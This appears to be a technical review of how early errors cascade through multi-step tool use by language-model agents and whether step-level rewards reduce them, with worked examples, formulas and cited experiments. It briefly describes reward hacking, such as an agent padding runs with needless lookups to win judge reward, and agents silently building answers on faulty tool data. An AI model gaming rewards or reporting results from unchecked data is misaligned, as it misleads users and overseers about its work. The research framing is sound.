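# Cascading errors in multi-step tool use by language models, and whether step-level rewards reduce them

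## How a tool-using model works, and how one wrong call spoils the rest

A large language model is a program that continues text. On its own it can only produce text based on its training and what the user has typed, so developers connect it to tools such as search engines, databases, calendars and programs that run code. A model that uses tools and decides what to do next after each result is usually called an agent. Many tasks need several tool calls, and later calls often depend on the results of earlier ones. One bad result near the start can then ruin everything that depends on it, even if the model handles every later step sensibly. This chain of errors is called a *cascade*.

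One proposed remedy is to reward the model during training for good intermediate steps as well as for a correct final answer. It is harder than it sounds to establish whether this reduces cascades or raises final scores in some other way.

### The loop of call and result

A language model uses a tool by writing a structured request that outside software, not the model, carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer lists the available operations and the form their inputs must take. The result of each request goes back into the conversation, and the model then either makes another request or writes its final answer. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same exchange, with a question about the weather in Paris as its example.

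The structured request is a *tool call*, which is either a tool's name and arguments or code to run. A *step* is one turn of the model, made up of its reasoning, one action and the result. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions that require several tools, uses a common format called ReAct, in which each step consists of a thought, an action, the action's input and an observation. A *run*, also called a "trajectory" or "rollout", is the whole sequence from the task to the final answer.

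ToolComp's eleven tools are fairly typical of those models use, and include web and encyclopedia search, current and past weather, stock prices, a calculator, and Python. A search tool takes a query in ordinary words and returns text that the model must interpret. A database query or API call (a request to another program through its fixed interface) needs exact arguments and returns a record. Code execution is the most flexible, since the model writes a program and receives its output, but a single action may contain dozens of operations, any of which can be wrong.

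Errors can cascade partly because the model knows a tool only through its description and results, so it cannot inspect the underlying data to check whether a returned record is the right one. Each new request also contains the conversation so far, including earlier results, so an early mistake stays in the text from which the model generates every later step unless the model corrects it or the software trims the history.

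### A wrong flight and a correct weather report

*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of rewards for tool use, illustrates dependent calls with the question "What is the weather at the destination of my next flight?" The model has to fetch the booking, read the destination from it, and only then request the weather. The *depth* of a task is the length of the longest chain of tools it requires. This task has a depth of two, because reading the destination from the booking needs no tool.

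Suppose the user flies to Lisbon on Thursday and to Oslo next month. The model calls the booking tool with the wrong month, and the tool returns a real, well-formed record for the Oslo flight. The model then makes a correctly formed call to the weather tool for Oslo and receives an accurate reading of minus three degrees and snow. It tells the user to expect snow, although it is 17 degrees and sunny in Lisbon.

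Only the booking call was wrong. The weather call and the answer each followed correctly from the record before them, but both were useless to the user. The booking call is the *decisive error*, the one that determined the failure. An early error cascades only if a later step depends on the part that went wrong. If the model had fetched the right city but the wrong seat number, the weather report would have been fine.

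*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) creates this kind of situation on purpose. The experimental software changes one argument in the first tool call after the model writes it but before the tool runs. The new argument is still valid in form, for instance London in place of Manchester. The model cannot refuse the change, so it can respond only by noticing that the observation concerns the wrong city and acting on that.

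The Oslo weather call can be marked wrong or right, depending on the grading rule. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tool-use runs with human labels on every step, marks steps +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). Its error-propagation rule also gives −1 to every later step that depends on a mistake, until the model corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask, so the Oslo call gets −1. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative rule that credits a call if it correctly continues from the value the model has, which makes the Oslo call right. Both rules are defensible. The first measures whether the step helped the user and the second measures whether the model handled its input competently, and the choice between them changes what a model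 learns from step rewards.

### Why silent errors travel further

Suppose the model leaves out the passenger's name instead of filling in the wrong month. The booking tool rejects the request and returns a message that the name is missing, so this is a *visible error*. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the software usually returns the message to the model with an error flag, and the model tries again with the missing information filled in. In the example, the second attempt finds Lisbon and the cascade never starts. If the booking service is down, the task fails, but the model can tell the user that it could not retrieve the flight.

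The wrong month produced a *silent error*, meaning that the call ran and returned a plausible but wrong result. Noorain and colleagues make a similar distinction. Syntactic errors break the required form, so the software that executes the call catches them, whereas semantic errors have valid form but wrong content and run without an error message. An error message adds a warning to the text that the model reads next. A silent error adds only a normal-looking record, so the model has no particular reason to recheck the call.

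Silent errors can also start with a tool, which may return stale data or only half of a file. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses the term *silent ingestion* for cases where the agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on it. For example, if a truncated read returns half the rows of a sales table, the agent can add them up correctly and still report the wrong total.

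A visible error can also start a cascade, because the model may ignore the error message or invent the missing value and carry on. Some silent errors, meanwhile, leave clues. The Oslo record presumably included a departure date that the model could have compared with today's. But the model has to notice such clues in time. Fan and colleagues point out that tool use often has irreversible side effects, such as sent emails or deleted files. If the user had asked for a hotel booking instead of a forecast, noticing the date after the payment would have been too late.

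### What is not a cascade

Long runs can fail through a series of independent errors, which can look like a cascade in the final score. For example, the model might find Lisbon correctly, request the forecast for the wrong day, and then misread Celsius as Fahrenheit. Neither mistake caused the other. Longer tasks give the model more chances to make mistakes, so its success rate would fall with length even if no error ever influenced another. In that case, the chance of completing the task is the product of each step's chance of success.

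Another is the decline in performance as the context, the text the model processes at each step, gets longer. This is commonly called *context rot*, as in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026). For example, the booking tool might return Lisbon, forty pages of search results might follow, and the model might then write "Lyon" in its weather call. No earlier step was wrong, but the model failed to use the correct city from its history.

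Noorain and colleagues separate these causes by scoring each step twice, once after a correct history supplied by the experimenters and once after the history the model produced itself. If p and g are the respective rates of correct calls, the propagation loss is L = 1 − g/p, the share of the model's accuracy lost to its own earlier mistakes. For example, a model that gets the fourth call right 80% of the time after a correct history and 60% of the time after its own has an L of 0.25. Context rot and fresh independent errors lower both rates, so the gap between them points to cascades.

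Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varies the context. One condition keeps the number of operations and turns fixed but shortens the history the model sees, and another puts all the operations into a single turn. These conditions separate the effect of the number of dependent steps from the effect of text length. They alone do not distinguish cascades from independent errors, because both become more common as steps accumulate.

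### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining outcome and step-level rewards, describes outcome rewards as reliable and hard to game when the check on the answer is trustworthy, but sparse, because they don't directly show which intermediate steps were useful.

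That gap is the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out how much each step of a run contributed to its result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3 that receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. A wrong call can also earn the full reward, as the wrong booking call would if Oslo and Lisbon happened to have the same weather.

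A *step-level reward*, or process reward, scores an intermediate step. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to a whole run, while a *process reward model* (PRM) scores individual steps. Researchers can train a PRM for the purpose or prompt a general model to act as judge. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model of each kind for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study of mathematical reasoning, using a distinction from earlier work by Uesato and colleagues. A program can also score without either model, by comparing an answer with a known one or checking a call against a rule.

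Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to estimate the probability that every step in a solution is correct. For example, step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a solution score of about 0.41. They use these solution scores for *best-of-N* selection, which means sampling N solutions to the same problem and keeping the one with the highest score. This does not change the model that produced the solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how PRMs are used both at test time, as here, and in reinforcement learning.

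Much of the training work uses *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task the model produces a group of runs, and each run's reward R yields an *advantage* A, which says how strongly to reinforce or discourage it:

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The advantage, A, is how far the run's reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the typical spread of rewards within the group. Runs above the average get a positive advantage, and those below it get a negative one. With outcome rewards, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the run gets the same A.

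Suppose one of eight runs answers the flight question correctly and gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The successful run has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. With four successes in eight, the advantages are +1 and −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, notes that a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation is larger advantages for questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. If all eight runs fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Kulkarni and colleagues add 0.0001 to the denominator to keep the division defined in that case.

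DeepSeekMath also gives a version for step-level rewards. It normalises each step's reward against all the step rewards in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its step to the end of the run. The advantages below are for a group of two runs, the one that went to Oslo and one that correctly found Lisbon, with only the two tool calls counted as steps.

| Reward | Oslo run: booking call | Oslo run: weather call | Lisbon run: booking call | Lisbon run: weather call |
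|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Steps, each marked on the input it had | −1.15 | +0.58 | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| Steps, with everything that depends on an error marked wrong | −2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Outcome reward penalises both calls in the Oslo run equally. Scoring each call on its own input penalises the booking call but reinforces the weather call, in which the model used the tool competently but failed to question the record. The error-propagation rule discourages the model from building on the bad record, but it also penalises a well-formed weather call. Lightman and colleagues avoid choosing between these two rules because their labels stop at the first incorrect step.

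### Where step scores come from, and how they can help

A program can supply the score by checking that the tool exists, that the arguments have the right names and types, and that the call executes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts this kind of check with a PRM, which has to predict whether a step is good. In the flight example, however, the wrong month passes all of these checks. A program catches a silent error only if it can compare the content with something, such as a known correct record.

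A learned judge can in principle do better there, since it might detect that a flight next month is not the next flight. But the judge can also be wrong, and *VeriGate* lists bias, poor calibration and *reward hacking* among the risks of PRMs. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, an agent could pad its runs with easy, needless lookups because the judge gives each one a high score.

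The remaining source is an estimate made by continuing the run many times. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) applies this to mathematics by completing a solution N times from a given step and checking the final answers. In the hard version, a step counts as good if any continuation reaches the correct answer; in the soft version, its score is the share that do. Suppose that, after the Oslo record, one continuation in eight rechecks the date and finds Lisbon. The booking call then gets a soft score of 0.125, but the hard version labels it good. The estimate measures whether the model can still succeed from that point, which is not quite the same as whether the step was correct. With tools, the method also requires restoring the outside world to its earlier state before each continuation, and Zhang stresses that feeding the same text back to the model does not do that.

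Step scores from any source can help in three ways. *Prevention* means the model makes fewer wrong steps. After training, for example, it fills in the right month more often. *Recovery* means the model repairs more of its wrong steps, as when it sees the date on the Oslo record and repeats the lookup. *Selection* means a better choice among several runs, so that the user receives the Lisbon answer even though the model goes to Oslo as often as before. All three raise the share of correct final answers, but so would an improvement unrelated to cascades, such as fewer slips in the last line of the answer. To tell these effects apart, a study has to count wrong steps and record what happened after them, as well as measure final scores.

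## What theory says about compounding errors and step rewards

The simplest model of a long run gives every step the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, and counts the run as a failure if any step is wrong. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a run of 20 steps succeeds only 36% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length at which the chance of success drops to s:

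n = ln s / ln p

When s is one half, a model that gets 95% of steps right can complete tasks of about 13 steps, a model at 99% about 69, and a model at 99.9% about 690. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points, therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

The formula pⁿ gives 36% whether the first mistake ruins every later step or only makes its own part of the answer wrong, so a success rate that matches pⁿ is weak evidence of cascading errors.

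### Adding repair

Agents sometimes notice a mistake and go back. Let c(t) be the chance that a run is on track after t steps. An on-track run stays on track with probability p, and an off-track run returns with probability r:

c(t+1) = c(t)p + (1 − c(t))r

If a run that is on track stays on track at each step with probability p = 0.95, and one that is off track recovers with probability r = 0.3, the chance of being on track falls from 100% to 95%, then to 92% and 90%. It settles at r/(1 − p + r), which is about 86%, because repairs then balance new errors. Halving the error rate without any repair gives only a 60% chance after 20 steps, and that chance keeps falling as the run continues.

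The equation makes repair look better than it is because it allows every mistake to be undone at any time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long runs, uses a model with a third state for permanent failure. An error contaminates the run with probability q, the agent recovers with probability r, and contamination turns into permanent failure with probability b. The table adds this third state to the example, with b set at 5% per off-track step.

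| Assumptions per step | On track after 20 steps | On track after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% errors, no repair | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% errors, no repair | 60% | 8% |
| 5% errors, 30% repair | 86% | 86% |
| 5% errors, 30% repair, 5% permanent failure | 78% | 47% |
| 5% errors, 60% repair, 5% permanent failure | 87% | 65% |
| 2.5% errors, 30% repair, 5% permanent failure | 88% | 67% |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes from its own illustrative numbers that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate, but with those numbers, halving the error rate helps slightly more than doubling the recovery rate. In the paper's model, runs fail permanently at a rate of roughly qb/(r + b) per step, where q is the error rate, r is the recovery rate and b is the rate of permanent failure after an error. Prevention and recovery therefore matter about equally when permanent failure is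 much less likely than recovery. The better target for training depends on how easily training can change each one, which the equations don't include.

### What constant rates leave out

A constant p does not account for differences between tasks. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and gets 10% of steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 5%, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would probably have failed anyway.

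*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long workflows of dependent API calls. Agents attempt each segment both alone and as part of a chain, so the results can be compared directly with pⁿ, which assumes that segments succeed or fail independently. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments on their own, so the formula predicts a 35% pass rate on chains of 20, but the actual rate was 72.7%. One likely reason is that a model that handles the early segments of a workflow tends to handle the later ones too. The other is that the grading checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, so a harmless early slip doesn't lower the score.

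Errors can also cluster within a run, which has the opposite effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that GPT-4's file edits in SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, eventually succeed 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that drop may reflect harder files. Sinha and colleagues also find that accuracy per step falls when the history contains the model's own mistakes, although models that reason at length before answering avoid the effect. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems right, and actual runs depart from independence in both directions.

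A constant recovery rate r hides at least as much, because visible errors are easier to repair than silent ones. Noorain and colleagues therefore give the two kinds separate recovery rates in their model. But they could not estimate either rate with the usual scoring rule, which compares each call with a fixed correct sequence. Their tools compute each output from hidden constants, so after an error an agent cannot work out the value that the correct sequence would contain. None of 580 wrong steps led back to that sequence, and the data would have been the same whether the agent repaired a fifth of its mistakes or none.

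Even a valid measurement of r is hard to compare between models. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) points out that when a model makes fewer mistakes, those that remain may be harder to repair. If training removed all the easily repaired errors, the measured recovery rate would fall even though the model had improved. A fair comparison needs the same error at the same point in the run, with the same number of steps remaining.

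### A chatbot that fits the formula

In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) blames compounding errors for the poor results of an agent that answers questions about program code. The paper compares three ways for a model to use Joern, a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. In the first, the model writes a query in Joern's own language. In the second, the structured pipeline, the model fills in a form with fixed fields and ordinary code turns the form into a query. In the third, the model works as an agent, calling analysis tools in a loop of up to ten steps. On 20 tasks with three attempts each, the agent built on Qwen 2.5 72B returned the correct result in 25.0% of trials, against 58.3% for the structured pipeline.

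The agent took 4.8 steps on average. Narasimhan calculates that 90% accuracy per step would give about 59% overall and calls this consistent with the gap, but 59% is far above the agent's 25%. A 25% success rate would require about 75% accuracy per step. That is possible, but the experiment did not measure accuracy per step, and some value would fit any success rate. Narasimhan concedes that the explanation is "structural rather than experimentally isolated".

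Some of the failures look like cascades, in which the agent picked a tool that returned a large, partly relevant result and then reasoned wrongly from it. Others do not, such as the 8 of 60 trials in which the agent ran out of steps without answering. Sometimes it also got the right result but garbled it in the final answer. The grading was stricter for the agent, whose written answer had to match raw output from Joern, and a looser comparison raises its score to 35.0%. Like the pipeline, direct query writing uses no tool loop, but it scored 43.3%, 15 points lower than the pipeline, even though the two designs take nearly the same number of steps. The form itself evidently helps, so the comparison between agent and pipeline mixes that benefit with any effect of the shorter chain.

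### Success rates as a half-life

METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a human needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a version of pⁿ fits METR's results well. The agent has a constant *hazard*, the chance of failing in the next minute of human task time if it has not failed already. Its success rate then halves with every additional T minutes:

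S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks. The formula predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people correct more of their errors.

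Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), in which λ sets the time scale and κ sets how the hazard changes. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord changed his mind in February 2026, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a half-life.

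The hazard can fall even if agents never settle into a task or repair their early mistakes, because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early and leave mostly easy tasks among the survivors. In the earlier example, where the model never errs on half its tasks and errs on 10% of steps in the rest, the failure rate among surviving runs falls from 5% at the first step to about 1.2% at the twentieth, although no run has become more reliable. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues more formally that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot separate a changing hazard within a task from differences between tasks. The curve's shape is also uncertain, since Hamilton found that METR's original logistic curve fitted about as well as the Weibull, and neither curve shows how often agents repair their mistakes.

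### Imitating an expert

Research on compounding errors predates tool-using language models. In *imitation learning*, a learner copies an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the learner to predict the expert's action at each step. Fine-tuning a language model on successful tool runs closely resembles this. The demonstrations contain only situations that the expert reached, so a learner that makes one mistake may end up in a situation that its training never covered.

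Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss of a learner trained to imitate an expert can grow with the square of the run's length. If the learner errs at rate ε in the expert's situations, its chance of making a mistake over H steps is about εH, and that mistake can lead to errors on up to H steps, which gives a bound of order εH². With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.2 if mistakes stay isolated and about 2 if the first mistake makes every later step wrong. At 40 steps the figures are 0.4 and 7.2, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the expected number of wrong steps when errors cascade.

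DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addresses the gap in the training data. The learner acts, the expert marks what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains that DAgger's guarantee depends on a recoverability parameter μ, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. The learner's loss is of order μH log|Π|/n, where n is the number of training episodes and |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner could end up with. If a wrong action takes only a step or two to correct, the loss grows linearly with H. If it can ruin the run, μ can be as large as H, and the growth is quadratic again. A mistaken flight lookup would have a small μ, and a mistaken payment would have a large one.

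Foster and colleagues also show that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. With a deterministic expert and n demonstrations, the loss is of order R log|Π|/n, where R is the largest possible total reward. H has disappeared. The result has four conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models normally train this way.
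- The learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's own.
- The total reward has a fixed range, as when a run earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the penalty is linear.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, the penalty grows by another factor of H.

This is consistent with pⁿ, which holds accuracy per step fixed as the run gets longer, whereas Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. The logarithmic loss controls how far the learner departs from the expert over the whole sequence, so under their conditions the error per step has to shrink as runs get longer. Longer tasks may still need a larger set of policies, in which case length matters through |Π|.

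The second condition is the most likely to fail. A small model that learns from a large one's runs may be unable to represent what the large one does, and a learner may lack information that the expert had. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that error amplification then returns. The learner's error can exceed that of the best available model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to H, and every other objective that sums a loss over steps has the same problem. A method that judges whole sequences could avoid the amplification in principle, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid it completely, even for a simple class of models.

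### When every run in the group fails

Reinforcement learning lets the model practise in situations that its own mistakes create, which training on demonstrations does not. But it needs some successes to learn from. If 1% of runs on a task succeed and training uses GRPO with groups of eight, the chance that a group contains no success is 0.99⁸, or 92%, and every advantage in such a group is zero.

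Long chains easily produce such low success rates. A model that gets 80% of its steps right and never repairs a mistake completes about 1% of 20-step tasks. On average, 16 of the 20 steps in its runs are right, but in 92% of groups no run succeeds, so outcome reward reinforces none of those steps. Larger groups help slowly, since it takes 69 runs to have an even chance of at least one success. Easier tasks help more, and at a success rate of 10% the share of groups without a success falls to 43%. In some experiments, outcome-only training collapses on deep tool chains.

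Step-level rewards can distinguish between failed runs. If seven runs looked up the wrong flight and the eighth found Lisbon but then misread the forecast, a step score can reinforce the eighth run's booking call. This is the clearest theoretical case for step rewards, but it depends on accurate scores. Scores that favour the wrong calls would also produce advantages, and the model would learn from them.

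### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can change which policy scores highest, as when needless lookups earn a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), gave a form of step reward that avoids this. It starts from a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising a situation s is, and rewards the change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

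Here s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. With γ = 1, adding up the rewards cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the final potential minus the starting potential. If the final potential is always 0, every run on the same task receives the same extra total, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

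In the flight example, let the potential Φ be 0.5 while the agent holds the correct destination and 0 otherwise. The agent gains 0.5 when it finds Lisbon and loses 0.5 when the run ends. A second, needless lookup adds no reward because Φ stays the same.

When every run in a group fails, taking back the step rewards by the end of each run leaves all the runs with the same total. A training method that credits the first call with the run's total reward therefore still cannot distinguish a good first call from a bad one. This kind of shaping helps methods that credit a call sooner, for instance by using a learned estimate of later rewards. A developer who does not take back the step rewards gets a usable signal from failed runs but loses the guarantee.

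In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reach a related result about scores that come from continuing a run many times. An action's *Q-value* is the chance of success if some fixed policy continues after that action, and Math-Shepherd's soft score estimates it. An action's *advantage* is its Q-value minus the average chance of success before the model chose it. (GRPO's advantage is a cruder comparison between whole runs.) Jia and colleagues prove that maximising the sum of advantages leads to the best policy, whichever policy continues the run, while maximising the sum of Q-values may not.

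A small example shows the difference. An agent can answer a question by searching the web or querying a database. Web search gives the right answer 90% of the time, whatever the agent does next. The database always gives the right answer if the agent then sets the date filter correctly, which it currently does half the time. The agent currently chooses between the two routes at random, so its chance of success before choosing is 70%.

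| Route | Q-values of the two calls | Sum of Q-values | Advantages of the two calls | Sum of advantages | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.2, 0 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Database with the correct filter | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.2, +0.5 | 0.3 | 100% |

Q-values favour web search because they count a promising position again at every step. Advantages favour the database because, like potential-based shaping, they measure only how much each step improves or worsens the position. The advantage equals the average shaped reward when the potential is the current policy's chance of success.

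### Whether outcome rewards are enough

Jia and colleagues' main theorem is that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step-level rewards by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the run. This goes against the usual case for step rewards. They conclude that any advantage of step rewards in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms.

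Their proof converts a fixed collection of runs, each with only a total score, into data with step rewards. It finds the function that assigns a reward to every state and action so that the rewards along each run add up as closely as possible to its total, then uses that function to supply the missing step rewards. An overestimate at one step could cancel an underestimate at another. But if many runs pass through the same state with different histories and continuations, errors before and after that state cannot vary much without making some of the totals wrong.

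The argument therefore needs runs that share states, and it needs the data to cover the states that a better policy would visit. Jia and colleagues measure this with a *state-action concentrability coefficient*:

C = max over steps, states and actions of d_new(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

Here d_new is how often the new policy takes action a in state s, and d_data is how often the policy that collected the data does. With N runs, the error in the estimated value of the new policy is at most of order H^(3/2) × √(C log(|𝓡|/δ)/N), where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. The bound assumes that the candidates include the true reward function.

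For example, a task might consist of 20 choices between two options, with data from a policy that chooses at random and a new policy that always picks the correct option. If the state records only which choice comes next, the new policy takes each correct action twice as often as the old one, so C is 2. Over whole runs, the old policy produces the correct sequence once in 2²⁰ attempts on average, so the ratio is about a million. The theorem shows that the ratio of 2 is sufficient, whereas earlier analyses seemed to depend on the ratio of a million.

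Long tool chains mostly lose this benefit. A language model chooses each call after reading the whole history, so the state at step 20 includes all the earlier choices and results, and two runs that differ at any step are in different states from then on. The first number then becomes as large as the second. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that generate text token by token, where the last state contains the entire run. The last state of a tool chain also contains the entire run, including the tools' results.

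Some chains may come closer to meeting the condition. Once the agent has found Lisbon, the forecast depends on the city and the date, not on how many searches came before. Software that replaces the full history with a short record of such facts would make runs share states. A model may learn to ignore irrelevant history without such software, though the theorem does not show that it will. Rare success is another obstacle. If the old policy succeeds in 1% of runs and success is visible in the final state, C is at least 100 for any policy that always succeeds.

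The theorem concerns a fixed collection of runs, whereas agents in reinforcement learning generate new ones as they improve. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to that setting in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They again find that step and outcome rewards need nearly the same amount of data under a coverage condition, but they also construct two-step problems in which outcome rewards need far more. In these problems, a learner with step rewards needs a number of runs that grows roughly with d², where d is the number of features that determine the reward, while a learner with only outcome rewards needs a number that grows exponentially in d. Outcomes can therefore be a very poor substitute for step rewards even in short tasks, depending on the form of the reward.

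The step rewards in these theorems also differ from those that developers use. In the theorems, step rewards add up to the final score. If a task gives a reward of 1 only for a correct answer, the step rewards are 0 until the last step, and the two kinds of data are identical. By contrast, a program that checks the booking against the correct date supplies information about the first call that a final score of 0 does not contain. The equivalence results do not rule out a benefit from that kind of check, nor do they predict whether it would come from fewer wrong calls or from more repairs.

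## Experiments that isolate the effect of an early error

Researchers can test whether early errors cause later ones in a particular task by changing the history before a tool call and measuring what the model does next. They have supplied correct histories, planted errors and repaired them, mostly in simple tasks where they know the right value at every step.

### A correct history against the model's own

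In the experiment by Noorain and colleagues, each tool call takes a whole number and returns another, which becomes the argument of the next call. A rule about odd and even numbers determines which tool to use. A wrong choice is a silent error because the wrong tool also returns an ordinary number. The researchers scored each call twice, once after a correct history of calls and once after the model's own history. The table shows the results for llama-3.1-8b, a small open model, averaged over all calls at each task depth.

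| Depth | Accuracy after a correct history | Accuracy after its own history | Propagation loss | Own-history accuracy predicted by simple compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% | 70% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% | 59% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% | 33% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% | 21% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% | 15% |

At depth 6, the model loses about 69% of the accuracy it has after a correct history, and another small model, allam-2-7b, loses 68%. Accuracy after a correct history also falls with depth, but much more slowly, so longer context alone cannot explain the loss.

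The last column shows the score predicted if mistakes are independent and every call after the first mistake counts as wrong. If p is the accuracy after a correct history, the prediction is the average of p, p² and so on up to the task's depth. This prediction is close to the measured scores, so the propagation loss mostly reflects how often the model gets a single call right and is not evidence that it handled calls worse after a mistake.

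Larger models made too few errors for a clear result. Qwen3.6-27b made none in 298 calls that followed its own history, so there were no cascades to measure. Llama-3.3-70b's errors did not seem to propagate at depth 4, but six of the seven occurred on the last call, where they could not affect later ones. At depth 6, its propagation loss was 19%, based on only 12 tasks.

### Why exact matching cannot detect recovery

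The scorer for the table compares each call with one fixed reference run, which is also why recovery rates could not be estimated. Suppose the model should send 41 to tool A, which would return 5,127, but it calls tool B by mistake and gets 9,310. Its instructions require it to pass the result to the next call, so it passes 9,310. The scorer marks that call wrong because the reference run has 5,127 there. The model never received 5,127 and cannot calculate it, so the scorer marks every later call wrong too.

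Exact matching accordingly marked all 869 calls that followed a mistake as wrong. Noorain and colleagues define the *severity* of a mistake as the share of accuracy that a model loses afterwards:

severity = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake / accuracy before any mistake)

If no correct calls follow a mistake, severity is 1 regardless of how well the language model handles the mistake. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the same data, which produced severity estimates of 0.92 and 0.73 when the correct value was exactly 1. The usual checks on the fitting procedure did not reveal the problem.

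They then rescored the stored outputs, crediting each call that was right for the number the model had. For example, passing 9,310 to the tool that the odd-even rule requires counts as correct. Severity fell to 0.15 for llama-3.1-8b (89% interval 0.02 to 0.27) and 0.32 for allam-2-7b (0.07 to 0.50). The final answer is wrong under either scoring method, but the lower figures suggest that the models mostly kept applying the rule correctly to bad data, as in the Oslo weather call.

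The mistake may not have caused all of even the remaining 0.15. Calls after a mistake come later in a run, and more of them come from deep tasks, where accuracy was lower even with a correct history. The figure for allam-2-7b is even weaker evidence, because that model tended to do the opposite of what the odd-even rule required. The tasks were also very simple. All 389 errors made after a correct history were wrong choices of tool rather than miscopied numbers, but a real API call might need six fields of text. Only llama-3.1-8b reached depth 8, on 23 tasks.

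### One wrong argument in the first call

An agent in Gurram's experiment can recover by repeating the first call with the right city or patient. Gurram ran the same model on the same task with and without the changed argument, producing 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models. The change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents solved the task without the change in 277 of those pairs, and failed it with the change in 186 of the 277.

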